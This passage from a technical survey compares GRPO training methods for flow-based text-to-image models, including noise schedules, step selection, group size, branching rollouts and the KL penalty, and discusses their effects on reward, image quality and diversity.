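The table below shows ten equal steps of each schedule, with a = 0.7 for Flow-GRPO. All figures are standard deviations. The total after each step combines the fresh noise with the predicted noise that the sampler keeps, and should match the target.

| Step | Target | Flow-GRPO, fresh | Flow-GRPO, total | DanceGRPO, fresh | DanceGRPO, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
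| 1.0 to 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 to 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

(DanceGRPO really takes 25 steps on FLUX, which lowers its fresh noise to 0.06 per step.)

In the denoising step from 0.9 to 0.8, when the composition can still change, fresh noise makes up 59% of the total noise variance in Flow-GRPO and about 1% in DanceGRPO. DanceGRPO also gives all images in a group the same starting noise, so the images in its groups probably differ less in composition than those in Flow-GRPO's.

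At t = 1, where Flow-GRPO's formula for σ_t would divide by zero, the code's use of 1 − s instead of 1 − t gives σ_t² = a²/Δ. Multiplying by the step length Δ leaves a variance of a², so the first step adds noise of standard deviation 0.7 however short it is. Slightly more than half of the noise variance is new after that step, so even two images with the same starting noise can soon diverge. (Enough noise to erase all influence of the starting noise would make the schedule memoryless.)

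DanceGRPO's schedule has a problem at the other end, near t = 0, because the correction term divides by t. If the last step runs from t = Δ to 0, it leaves noise with standard deviation √(σ²Δ + σ⁴/4). At σ = 0.3, this is 0.105 with ten steps and still 0.046 with a thousand. Flow-GRPO's noise shrinks as t approaches 0, so a thousand steps would leave less than 0.001. Wang and Yu likewise note that the error near t = 0 can stay large even with many sampling steps.

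### How leftover noise distorts the reward

Grain left in the pictures can reverse their ranking within a group. Suppose two portraits would score 0.62 and 0.60 when clean, and grain lowers the first score by 0.04 and the second by 0.01. The scores become 0.58 and 0.59, so training favors the portrait with the lower clean score.

A model can also learn to make images that hold up well under noise, which is useless once it switches to the ODE sampler, which adds no noise. *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that scorers such as PickScore and HPS may also reward the fine texture of the noise over a coherent image.

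CPS, short for coefficients-preserving sampling, removes the excess noise. With x̂_0 for the predicted image and x̂_1 for the predicted noise, its step is

x_s = (1 − s)·x̂_0 + s·cos(ηπ/2)·x̂_1 + s·sin(ηπ/2)·ξ

The squares of the sine and cosine add to 1, so the total noise is always s. η runs from 0, which gives the ODE sampler, to 1, which replaces all of the predicted noise. At η = 0.7, the step from 0.5 to 0.4 keeps 0.18 of predicted noise and adds 0.36 of fresh noise, for a total of 0.40 (the square root of the sum of their squares). Flow-GRPO adds only 0.22 of fresh noise in that step at a = 0.7, so a setting of 0.7 gives different amounts of noise in the two samplers.

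The last CPS step adds no noise and leaves a clean image, but the Gaussian for that step has zero variance, so computing its log-probability would require dividing by zero. Wang and Yu therefore replace the log-probability at every step with −‖x_s − μ_θ‖², which omits the division by 2σ². CPS did not converge when the division was kept. The replacement is not a true log-probability, and it changes how much each step counts in the update.

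CPS raised preference scores more than the original samplers did. On FLUX.1-schnell, a four-step model, PickScore rose from 21.86 to 23.39 with Flow-GRPO's sampler and to 23.78 with CPS. On FLUX, HPS reached 0.364 with DanceGRPO's sampler and 0.377 with CPS. The gains were smaller or absent for rule-based rewards, which grain probably affects less. Text accuracy was 0.966 with Flow-GRPO and 0.975 with CPS, and GenEval scores without a KL penalty were 0.95 with Flow-GRPO and 0.94 with CPS. None of these scores measures diversity.

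Zou and colleagues, who argue that CPS's results vary too little, tested it on points split equally between an inner and an outer ring. CPS put too few points on the outer ring, even with 80 steps. One reason is that it replaces the same share of the noise in every step, regardless of the step's length, so taking more steps adds randomness instead of bringing the sampler closer to the SDE. If the same bias affects images, unusual images will appear less often in training than in the original model's output.

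Wang and Yu also describe a simpler fix, which keeps the SDE but makes the noise proportional to t (σ_t = ηt). This schedule is finite at t = 1 and falls to zero at t = 0. With η = 1 and ten steps, a slightly adjusted version leaves only about 0.1% too much noise after each step. They show clean sample images from it but no training results.

### Choosing the steps

The sampler can add noise at some steps and not others, and training can use a subset of the noisy steps. DanceGRPO and MixGRPO each train on only some of the steps. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) proposes G²RPO, which makes one step random at a time. *E-GRPO* (2026) merges steps that have little noise, and *DenseGRPO* (2026) sets a separate noise level for each step.

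| Method | Random steps | Trained steps |
|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | All | A random 60% |
| MixGRPO | A moving window of 4 out of 25 | The same 4 |
| G²RPO | One per group | That step, with each step in the first half taking a turn |
| E-GRPO | Selected steps, some of them merged | The same steps |
| DenseGRPO | All, with noise adjusted for each | All, with a separate reward for each |

**DanceGRPO** (Xue et al.) compared five choices of training steps on HunyuanVideo-T2I: the first 30%, a random 30%, the last 40%, a random 60%, and all of them. The first 30% contributed far more than their share of the reward gain, but training on them alone still did worse than training on all steps, probably because the model also has to learn to refine details. The random 60% was a compromise between compute and reward. The comparison did not include diversity.

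**MixGRPO** adds noise only inside a window of four denoising steps and uses the ODE sampler for the rest. The window starts at the noisiest steps and moves one step toward the finished image every 25 training iterations. Li and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS, PickScore and ImageReward together, so UnifiedReward is the only held-out score below.

| Training | Steps trained | Seconds per iteration | HPS | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
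|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.313 | 1.088 | 3.370 |
| DanceGRPO | 14, random | 291 | 0.356 | 1.436 | 3.397 |
| DanceGRPO | 4, random | 150 | 0.334 | 1.335 | 3.374 |
| DanceGRPO | First 4 | 150 | 0.333 | 1.235 | 3.325 |
| MixGRPO | Window of 4 | 149 | 0.369 | 1.645 | 3.419 |

The comparison with four-step DanceGRPO is the most informative because the two methods use about the same compute. When DanceGRPO trains on four steps, the other 21 still add noise that changes the reward, and this change is wrongly attributed to the trained steps. MixGRPO adds noise only at the steps it trains. MixGRPO's result also includes CPS, but CPS accounts for little of the gain, since HPS was already 0.367 with the ordinary SDE step.

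In a default run of 300 iterations, the window reaches only the 15th of the 25 steps. Even a window fixed on the first four steps reached an HPS of 0.354, about three quarters of the moving window's gain, and an ImageReward of 1.580, about nine tenths of the gain. A window in random positions reached an HPS of 0.365 but an ImageReward of only 1.513. Results for other settings were less regular. For example, moving the window every 30 iterations instead of every 25 lowered HPS from 0.367 to 0.350. Li and colleagues attribute this to over-optimization of particular steps, but such a sharp drop from a small change could also be partly chance.

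In another test, the trained model handled the early denoising steps and the original model finished the image. The test helps locate both the gains and the damage.

| Share of steps by the trained model | HPS | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.313 | 1.089 | 3.369 |
| 20% | 0.342 | 1.372 | 3.386 |
| 40% | 0.356 | 1.539 | 3.395 |
| 80% | 0.366 | 1.610 | 3.411 |
| 100% | 0.369 | 1.607 | 3.378 |

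Using the trained model for only the first fifth of the steps gave about half of the total gain in HPS and ImageReward. Using the original model for the last fifth barely lowered HPS and raised the held-out score, so some of the damage evidently occurs late in denoising. Li and colleagues recommend this mixture as a remedy for reward hacking, though they acknowledge that hacking still appears late in training. The mixture may well clean up textures, but it probably can't restore lost compositions, because the trained model still determines the composition.

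In **G²RPO**, Zhou and colleagues start all 12 images in a group from the same noise and run the ODE sampler to a chosen step. At that step they add different noise to each image, then finish all of them with the ODE sampler, so any difference in reward must come from the noise added at that step. They repeat this for every step in the first half of denoising.

They also finish each image three times, once with every remaining step, once with every second step and once with every third, and add up the three advantages. A change that scores well at only one level of detail then gets less credit. This yields roughly 300 scored images per prompt, compared with 12 in DanceGRPO, so the two methods may use quite different amounts of compute for the same number of updates.

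| Training on FLUX | Reward | HPS | CLIP score | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.305 | 0.388 | 3.621 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS | 0.353 | 0.375 | 3.548 |
| G²RPO | HPS | 0.385 | 0.355 | 3.487 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS and CLIP | 0.331 | 0.389 | 3.569 |
| MixGRPO | HPS and CLIP | 0.363 | 0.399 | 3.661 |
| G²RPO | HPS and CLIP | 0.376 | 0.406 | 3.783 |

With two rewards, G²RPO did best on every score. With HPS alone, it raised HPS the most, but its CLIP score and UnifiedReward fell further below the original model's than DanceGRPO's did. More accurate credit assignment makes the optimizer better at raising the reward, including by exploiting the flaws of a poor one.

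Zhou and colleagues report that the version with only one way of finishing each image "increasingly collapse[s] into a narrower domain", which comes close to a claim about diversity. They cite a prompt-following benchmark on which this version scored lower than the full method for style and layout. But the benchmark scores each image separately, so it doesn't test diversity between seeds.

**E-GRPO.** Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, late steps add little noise and so have low entropy. Performance fell dramatically when training used only the last eight steps, while training on only the early steps gave strong results with less computation. E-GRPO therefore merges neighboring low-entropy steps into longer random ones, so that all trained steps provide about the same amount of exploration. This adaptive merging worked better than merging a fixed number of steps. The comparison used HPS, CLIP, PickScore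 and ImageReward, none of which measures diversity.

Merging steps leaves more excess noise, because the excess grows with step length. With the ordinary SDE rule and a = 0.7, one step from t = 0.4 to 0.2 ends with noise of 0.28 instead of 0.20, while a step from 0.3 to 0.2 ends at 0.22. The benefit of wider exploration could therefore depend on whether the sampler corrects for the excess.

DenseGRPO credits each denoising step separately, whereas most methods give every step in a rollout the same credit. It uses the ODE sampler to finish the image from each intermediate state, scores the result, and credits each step with the change in score. For example, a step that raises the score from 0.50 to 0.56 gets a credit of 0.06, and if the next step lowers the score to 0.53, that step gets −0.03. The credits add up to the difference between the rollout's final score and the score of the image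 that the ODE sampler would have produced from the same starting noise.

These step rewards also show whether a step has a suitable amount of noise. If nearly every random change at a step makes the picture worse, the noise there is probably too strong, and if the changes barely affect the score, it is probably too weak. DenseGRPO plots the step rewards at a = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, concludes that no single level suits the whole process, and calibrates the noise for each step. The extra scoring takes a lot of computation and could add 55 network evaluations to a ten-step rollout if every completion followed the original schedule. The calibration is based on rewards during training, so it doesn't directly protect variety in the finished model.

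### Do varied rollouts keep the model varied?

GRPO needs the images in a group to differ, and *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) describes diverse rollouts as a key requirement. But a model that produces varied groups in training could still generate nearly the same face from every seed with the ODE sampler. The finished model's diversity has to come from the starting noise alone.

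As MixGRPO moves its window of noisy steps toward the end of denoising, the images in a group become more alike, because late noise changes only details. This narrowing comes from where the noise is added, so it isn't evidence that the model has lost variety.

Noise during training could still raise or lower the finished model's diversity. More early noise brings more kinds of composition into a group, so rare ones can be rewarded before the model stops producing them. But it also lets training compare compositions more efficiently, which could make the highest-scoring one dominate sooner. If noise were confined to late steps, training would mostly compare versions of the same composition, and might do less to favor one composition over another.

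The existing evidence can't separate these effects. In the DivGenBench comparison by Chen and colleagues, Flow-GRPO lost far more variety than DanceGRPO at nearly the same HPS, which fits the idea that strong early noise speeds up the collapse. But the two methods also differ in starting noise and other settings. Low early noise is not enough to prevent the problem, since Xue and colleagues saw images from different seeds become more alike with DanceGRPO too. A better test would be to train the same generator several times, varying the noise level and the steps that receive noise, stop each run at the same reward, and compare images from many seeds using the ODE sampler.

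## How do group size and shared starting points shape learning?

GRPO learns only from differences between the images in a group. Those differences depend on the noise, the number of images, and how much of the denoising the images share.

### What the group estimates

The group mean estimates the current model's average reward for the prompt. If individual image rewards have standard deviation s, the mean of G independent images typically differs from the true average by s/√G, so halving the error takes four times as many images. The last column below gives the chance that a group contains at least one image of a rare kind, such as a side view that makes up 5% of the model's output.

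| Images in the group | Typical error of the mean | Chance of at least one rare image |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50s | 19% |
| 8 | 0.35s | 34% |
| 12 | 0.29s | 46% |
| 24 | 0.20s | 71% |
| 48 | 0.14s | 91% |

An imprecise mean does less harm than these errors suggest. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation and clips, using a group of G images multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G without changing its direction. For the same total number of images, the smaller error in the mean with groups of 24 lowers the variance by only about 4% compared with groups of 12. Two groups of 12 also contain as many rare images on average as one group of 24. Much of the benefit of larger groups probably comes from having more images, which a developer could also get by using more prompts.

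Later papers have mostly stayed close to Flow-GRPO's 24 images per prompt or DanceGRPO's 12. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 8, *AdaGRPO* (Bu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses 12, *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses 16, and *TMPO* uses 27.

### How trivial differences become full-sized advantages

Suppose a group contains eight equally good pictures of a harbor, and the scorer rates dark images slightly higher. It gives 0.702 to the four darker pictures and 0.700 to the four lighter ones. The standard deviation is 0.001, so the dark pictures get an advantage of +1 and the light ones −1, a difference of 2. In a group whose quality varies, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same 0.002 gap in score would change an advantage by only 0.04. The scorer's bias therefore has 50 times as much effect on the advantages when the images are otherwise equal.

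Wang, Li and colleagues call this the "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. When they trained FLUX with Flow-GRPO on UnifiedReward, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style while the reward kept rising. With HPSv2 as the reward, colors became severely oversaturated and quality began to collapse around step 160. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, which fits their explanation, but the two scorers also have different biases. All eight images in a group started from the same noise, which probably made their scores cluster more.

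Pref-GRPO replaces scores with comparisons. A vision-language model picks the better image in every pair from the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. An image that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 0.71. GRPO then calculates advantages from these win rates as usual.

The paper argues that this works because win rates are more spread out than scores. But GRPO divides by the spread of the win rates too, so the advantages end up the same overall size. If the judge also picked every dark harbor over every light one, and ties counted as losses, the advantages would again be +1 and −1. Win rates do limit outliers. In a group of eight, one image far above the rest can get an advantage of about 2.65 with raw scores, while the top image in a strict ranking gets 1.53. The judge may also have less bias than the scorer it replaces.

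One experiment separates the two changes by converting ordinary UnifiedReward scores into win rates. UniGenBench and GenEval measure prompt fidelity, and ImageReward is a held-out preference score.

| Reward used to train FLUX | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 1.38 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 1.39 |
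| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 1.44 |

In the sample pictures, the conversion alone greatly reduced the drift toward darker images, so the way GRPO scales rewards seems to matter. However, the conversion produced only 0.7 points of the 5.8-point gain over UnifiedReward scores on UniGenBench, and most of the gain came from the better judge.

Pairwise judging is practical for small groups. With eight images per prompt, it increased the time needed to compute rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With 16 images, it increased the time from 5 to 22 seconds, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. A group of 24 would need 276 comparisons.

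The diagnosis applies less directly to Flow-GRPO's own code. According to Lee and colleagues, the code subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch, which covers many prompts. If that deviation were 0.05, the harbor pictures would get advantages of only ±0.02. The batch-wide deviation includes differences between easy and hard prompts, so it can stay large even when the rewards within each group are nearly equal. Dividing by it would also slow the rate at which one kind of image crowds out another. In the example of noon and sunset beaches, a batch-wide deviation of 0.2 would speed up the takeover by a factor of only 5, instead of about 20.

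Bu and colleagues object instead to using the group mean as the baseline. In a group of poor images, the least bad one gets a positive advantage, even if it falls well below the model's usual standard. AdaGRPO therefore adds a second advantage, measured against a running average of rewards over many prompts. On FLUX trained with HPSv2, this raised the reward from 0.351 to 0.356. The original behavior may not be a mistake, however, since training should encourage the best available attempt on a hard prompt.

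### Keeping only the extremes

*Expand and Prune* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with clustered rewards that is nearly the reverse of the one in Pref-GRPO. Many images in a group score close to the mean, so their advantages are near zero and they contribute almost nothing to the update, yet they take as much computation as the others. Both problems can occur at once, because dividing by the standard deviation sets the overall size of the advantages but still leaves images near the mean with small ones.

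Ge and colleagues first tried generating 24 images and training on the 12 whose rewards had the largest variance. Such a subset always consists of some of the highest-scoring images and some of the lowest. Training on it raised PickScore more than training on all 24. Choosing 12 at random didn't help with the clustering.

The full method, Pro-GRPO, avoids finishing images that it will discard. It starts 48 rollouts of ten steps each. After step 5, it previews every image by jumping to the end in a single ODE step, scores the previews, and keeps the 24 whose scores vary the most. It repeats this after step 7 and keeps 12. A version that uses less compute starts with 24 rollouts and narrows them to 16 and then 12.

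| Training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Images per prompt | Computation | PickScore (reward) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 24 | 100% | 23.32 | 1.298 |
| Pro-GRPO, cheaper version | 24, then 16, then 12 | 59% | 23.72 | 1.381 |
| Pro-GRPO | 48, then 24, then 12 | 74% | 24.01 | 1.397 |

Starting with more images helped, but with diminishing returns. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, with the final group fixed at 8, starting with 32, 48 and 64 images gave HPS rewards of 0.386, 0.391 and 0.393. Pruning too early worked less well, probably because a preview from a very noisy state is blurry and its score is a poor predictor of the finished image's score.

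Xue and colleagues had found something similar with DanceGRPO when they trained Stable Diffusion on the eight best and eight worst images from pools of 16, 64 and 256 per prompt. The model learned much faster with larger pools, but generating them took a lot of compute, so they made this selection step optional.

Ge and colleagues say they aim to maximize "trajectory diversity", but they select for variety in reward, not appearance. Their method would drop a side view of an elephant with an average score, but could keep two nearly identical front views if both scored high. They report quality and prompt-fidelity scores but no measure of how much the trained model's images differ between seeds.

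### Different group sizes for different prompts

A fixed group size can waste images on prompts from which the model learns little. If the model already draws a single apple correctly every time, 24 more images for that prompt all get the same full reward, so their advantages are zero. *SuperFlow* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore varies the number of images per prompt. It also keeps a running estimate of each prompt's average reward, so the baseline doesn't depend entirely on the current group and groups can be much smaller. Maximum group sizes of 5 and 6 gave better results than 4 or 7.

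It isn't clear which prompts get the larger groups. According to the paper's introduction, prompts whose rewards vary more get more images, but the paper's formula does the opposite. It ranks prompts by √(v(1 − v)), where v is the estimated average reward, and gives fewer images to prompts for which this quantity is higher. The quantity is the standard deviation of a reward that is either 0 or 1, but it can be a poor guide to how much a continuous score such as PickScore varies.

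SuperFlow also changes how much each denoising step counts, and an ablation separates the two parts.

| Training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.783 | 0.725 | 0.854 |
| Variable group size only | 0.794 | 0.703 | 0.865 |
| Step weighting only | 0.798 | 0.826 | 0.863 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.841 | 0.866 |

Variable group sizes alone helped slightly on two tasks but hurt on text, where step weighting produced nearly all of the improvement. The Flow-GRPO baseline reached only 0.78 on GenEval, far below the 0.95 in the original paper, so these comparisons may reflect early learning more than final performance.

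Chen, Xu and colleagues present variable groups as a remedy for "entropy collapse", in which outputs become less diverse late in training. Their evidence is that rewards keep improving. But rewards can improve while images from different seeds become more alike, so this doesn't show that the method preserves diversity.

### One starting noise or many?

Flow-GRPO draws separate starting noise for each image in a group, which Nahim and colleagues describe as the general practice for GRPO on flow models, but DanceGRPO and Pref-GRPO give all images in a group the same starting noise.

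Xue and colleagues' evidence for sharing starting noise is a visual comparison of HunyuanVideo clips of water splashing in a glass, where separate noise led to reward hacking. This comparison doesn't show that image generators have the same problem, and Flow-GRPO learns well with separate noise.

Sharing one starting noise across a prompt's images makes the learning signal cleaner. Suppose differences in starting noise give rewards a standard deviation of 0.04, and the noise added during denoising contributes another 0.03. With separate starts, the total is 0.05, and only 36% of the variance comes from the steps that training can adjust, compared with all of it when the start is shared. Separate starts would therefore need nearly three times as many images for an equally precise update. The extra variance might explain some of the instability in video, if the starting noise strongly affects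 a clip's score. However, sharing means each update covers fewer starting points. DanceGRPO's 384 images per iteration come from only 32 starting noises, one for each prompt.

Using separate starting noises within a group does not, on average, eliminate more kinds of image than using a shared one, because training can adjust only the denoising steps. Suppose one starting noise leads to a noon beach and another to a sunset. A group with separate starts can include both, whereas a group with one shared start might contain only noon beaches. If a noon image scores below the group average because of its start, GRPO discourages the random noise in its denoising steps, but these updates cancel out over many rollouts from that start. The remaining updates reflect how step noise affects reward from a given start, which both kinds of group measure.

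Before division and clipping, the average update is therefore the same whether or not the images share a starting point. A group of similar images doesn't in itself push the model toward similar images, and the model can come to produce mostly sunsets with either arrangement.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks the equivalence. In the example above, a shared start lowers the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.03, so every difference in reward counts 1.67 times as much. Shared starts could therefore worsen the illusory advantage, particularly when all the images look nearly the same.

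The available results don't settle which arrangement preserves more diversity, because DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO also use different noise schedules and group sizes.

### Rollouts that split partway

Images can share their early denoising steps as well as their starting noise. In a branching rollout, the sampler denoises one image for a while, then adds several different samples of noise to it and continues with each result separately. The sampler computes the shared steps only once, and comparing the branches shows what difference the later noise made.

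*BranchGRPO* (2025) splits the rollout repeatedly, so it forms a tree. By default, the splits occur at steps 0, 3, 6 and 9. The reported computation matches a tree that divides in two at each split, giving 16 finished images after about 20 steps. Without sharing, each image would need about 20 network evaluations.

| Steps where the rollout splits | Network evaluations per image | Seconds per iteration | HPS | ImageReward |
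|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, 9 | 13.7 | 493 | 0.363 | 1.603 |
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | 11.6 | 416 | 0.359 | 1.594 |
| 0, 5, 10, 15 | 9.4 | 340 | 0.354 | 1.565 |

Later splits save more computation but lower the scores slightly. BranchGRPO can also save time by leaving parts of the tree out of the weight update. Skipping some levels cut the time per iteration from 493 to 314 seconds and raised HPS from 0.363 to 0.369.

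A tree also allows better credit assignment. Suppose the first split leads to a left branch with images scoring 0.9 and 0.5, and a right branch with images scoring 0.6 and 0.4. The overall mean is 0.6, so ordinary GRPO would discourage every step behind the 0.5 image, including the early ones that led left. But the left branch averages 0.7 and the right branch 0.5, so going left was probably a good choice and later steps caused the low score. BranchGRPO combines the rewards of all the images below each split, so early steps are judged by all of those images instead of just one. Weighting the images by the probability of their paths gave an HPS of 0.363, compared with 0.361 for a plain average.

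*TreeGRPO* (2025) similarly uses the ODE sampler for the shared stretches and adds noise only in short windows where the tree splits. It then passes the final rewards back through the tree, averaging them with weights based on log-probability, so each segment between splits gets its own advantage.

*TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) splits each branch only once. As *Reward Score Matching* (2026) explains, the method has three stages:

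1. Generate one complete image with the ODE sampler, keeping all the intermediate states.
2. Return to each intermediate state and take one noisy step from it several times, producing several slightly different states.
3. Finish each of these with the ODE sampler and score the images.

As in G²RPO, a single noisy step then gets all the credit for differences in the scores of images that branch from the same state. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the same account and calls the method a "branched-SDE sampler". With the total group size held at 24, branching improved GenEval by about 5%. (The method also reweights the gradient across steps, which had a larger effect.)

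TempFlow-GRPO can use more sampling computation than Flow-GRPO, even though its branches share their first steps. With ten steps and a branch at each one, finishing a branch takes 4.5 network evaluations on average instead of 10. But each branch provides training data for only one step, while a Flow-GRPO rollout provides it for all ten. TempFlow-GRPO therefore uses about 4.5 times as much sampling computation per trained step, but it assigns credit more precisely.

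### What can late branches compare?

The earlier a rollout splits, the more its branches can differ. For the DiverseGRPO paper, Liu, Huang and colleagues generated images that shared increasing numbers of denoising steps and measured their similarity with DreamSim. Sharing the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total increase in similarity, so images that split after that point keep only about a third of the possible variety.

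Late branches can therefore show whether fur looks better sharp or soft, but usually not whether the elephant should face the camera or stand side-on. They also provide no direct evidence about the shared steps, because all the compared images went through the same ones. A tree that splits both early and late lets us compare both kinds of choice.

*Multi-GRPO* (2025) concentrates its splits in the early steps because these influence the final image most. TMPO uses three split points with three branches at each, which gives its 27 images. It begins training with splits at early steps and gradually moves them later, so training focuses on broad alternatives first and then on details.

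A tree's images also give less information about the prompt as a whole than the same number of independent images. If the rewards of 16 images have an average pairwise correlation of 0.5, their mean estimates the prompt's average reward about as well as the mean reward of two independent images would. This matters little for choosing between branches of one tree, but it makes the group mean a poor measure of how well the model handles the prompt.

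Groups that split late in denoising contain similar images, but the trained model may still produce varied ones, as when noise is confined to late steps. However, the same network handles every step, so training on late steps can also change what it does in early ones.

The ablations of BranchGRPO and TempFlow-GRPO report rewards and other scores for single images, so they don't test this. Liu, Huang and colleagues measured how rollouts diverge, not how training on branched rollouts changes the finished model.

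## What does the KL penalty protect, and what does it cost?

The KL penalty grows as the model's predicted velocity moves away from the reference model's. In Flow-GRPO's experiments, it prevented most of the damage to quality and diversity without lowering the final reward, but it slowed training. Later papers disagree about whether the penalty is necessary and whether it is enough, and several propose replacements.

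### How much does each denoising step count?

For one denoising step, Liu and colleagues give the penalty as

KL = (Δ/2)·(σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t)²·‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

Under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, σ_t = a√(t/(1 − t)), both terms in the first bracket are proportional to √((1 − t)/t). The formula then simplifies to

KL = (Δ/2)·(a/2 + 1/a)²·((1 − t)/t)·‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

For steps of equal length, the weight on a squared velocity change is therefore proportional to (1 − t)/t. That ratio is 1/9 at t = 0.9 and 9 at t = 0.1, so the penalty for the same change is 81 times as large near the end of denoising as near the start. DanceGRPO's constant noise would give much more even weights, but it omits the penalty by default.

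| Time t | Relative weight, Flow-GRPO's schedule | Relative weight, constant noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 81 | 2.0 |

The KL penalty is weakest in the early sampling steps, which matter most for variety because they largely fix the composition. It could preserve textures while still letting every portrait drift toward the same pose.

The weighting is uneven because KL divergence measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart, and a small shift in the mean is hard to detect when the step also adds a lot of noise. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that the sum of the penalties is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two models' finished images.

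However, that bound applies to images from the random sampler, and users get images from the ODE sampler. The ODE sampler adds no fresh noise to mask a small early change in velocity, so the change can affect the composition more than one would expect from the penalty.

### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks, with and without the KL penalty. They set the penalty's weight β to 0.04 for GenEval and text legibility and to 0.01 for PickScore. The last four columns below show scores on the general DrawBench prompts. DeQA is a vision-language model that rates technical quality, including distortion and damaged texture.

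| Training | Task score | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no KL | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with KL | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text, no KL | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text, with KL | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore, no KL | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
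| PickScore, with KL | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

The models trained with and without the KL penalty both reached 0.95 on GenEval, but the one trained without it lost about a third of its DeQA score and half of its ImageReward. With the penalty, DeQA barely changed and ImageReward rose. The pattern was the same in the text-rendering runs, but the losses were smaller.

In PickScore training, by contrast, image quality did not decline without the penalty, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overlap between PickScore and the scores they used for testing. But diversity collapsed, as the images converged on a single style and different seeds gave almost the same picture. The penalty prevented this in their sample images.

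Liu and colleagues argue from their learning curves that the KL penalty does more than slow training. If that were all it did, it would be no better than stopping early. The runs with KL improved more slowly at first, but they eventually matched the reward of the runs without it and preserved image quality. The GenEval scores support this argument, since two models with the same reward differ by 1.24 in DeQA. The final scores don't rule out that stopping early would have preserved some of that quality, because the run without KL may have reached 0.95 well before it ended and lost quality afterward.

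The protection was incomplete even in these runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking still occurs for certain prompts.

### Why do other papers disagree?

Xue and colleagues left the penalty out of DanceGRPO after seeing "minimal performance differences" without it. If "performance" means reward, this agrees with Flow-GRPO, whose final rewards were also nearly the same with and without the penalty. The penalty's benefits appeared in held-out quality scores and in variety across seeds. DanceGRPO's FLUX model, trained on HPS without KL, became worse at following prompts. A similar reward is therefore weak evidence that the penalty is unnecessary.

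The collapses in the GRPO-Guard and DiverseGRPO papers came from runs without KL, so they are consistent with Flow-GRPO's results and don't count against its claim of very little reward hacking. In the GRPO-Guard paper's GenEval run, for example, ImageReward fell from 1.06 to 0.85 and UnifiedReward from 3.31 to 3.05. Wang and colleagues left KL out because, they say, it slows improvement in true quality as well as in the proxy reward, and the DiverseGRPO paper gives a similar reason. Neither reason rules out a good result from a longer run with KL.

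The DRIFT paper included a KL penalty and still found a severe loss of diversity, but its KL weight (β) of 0.001 was a tenth of Flow-GRPO's setting for PickScore.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report stronger evidence against Flow-GRPO's claim in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*. They kept the penalty in their Flow-GRPO baselines. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text legibility, accuracy rose from 0.566 to 0.845 but ImageReward fell from 1.13 to 1.03. The pictures became simpler, with large lettering in the center. Liu and colleagues had seen ImageReward rise on the same task with the same generator. A lower β could explain the difference, since Ye and colleagues used 0.01 in their main video experiments, a quarter of Flow-GRPO's value for text.

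Ye and colleagues trained Cosmos2.5, a video generator, with KL penalty weights (β) from 0.001 to 0.1. After 256 iterations, they found severe reward hacking throughout this range, and people preferred the original model's videos. Flow-GRPO's success with the KL penalty may therefore not carry over to longer training on learned video rewards.

### The price in training time

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how much the penalty reduces performance when the number of training steps is fixed. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw one to nine objects and also tested it on ten and eleven. The table gives counting accuracy after 2,000 steps.

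| Training | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
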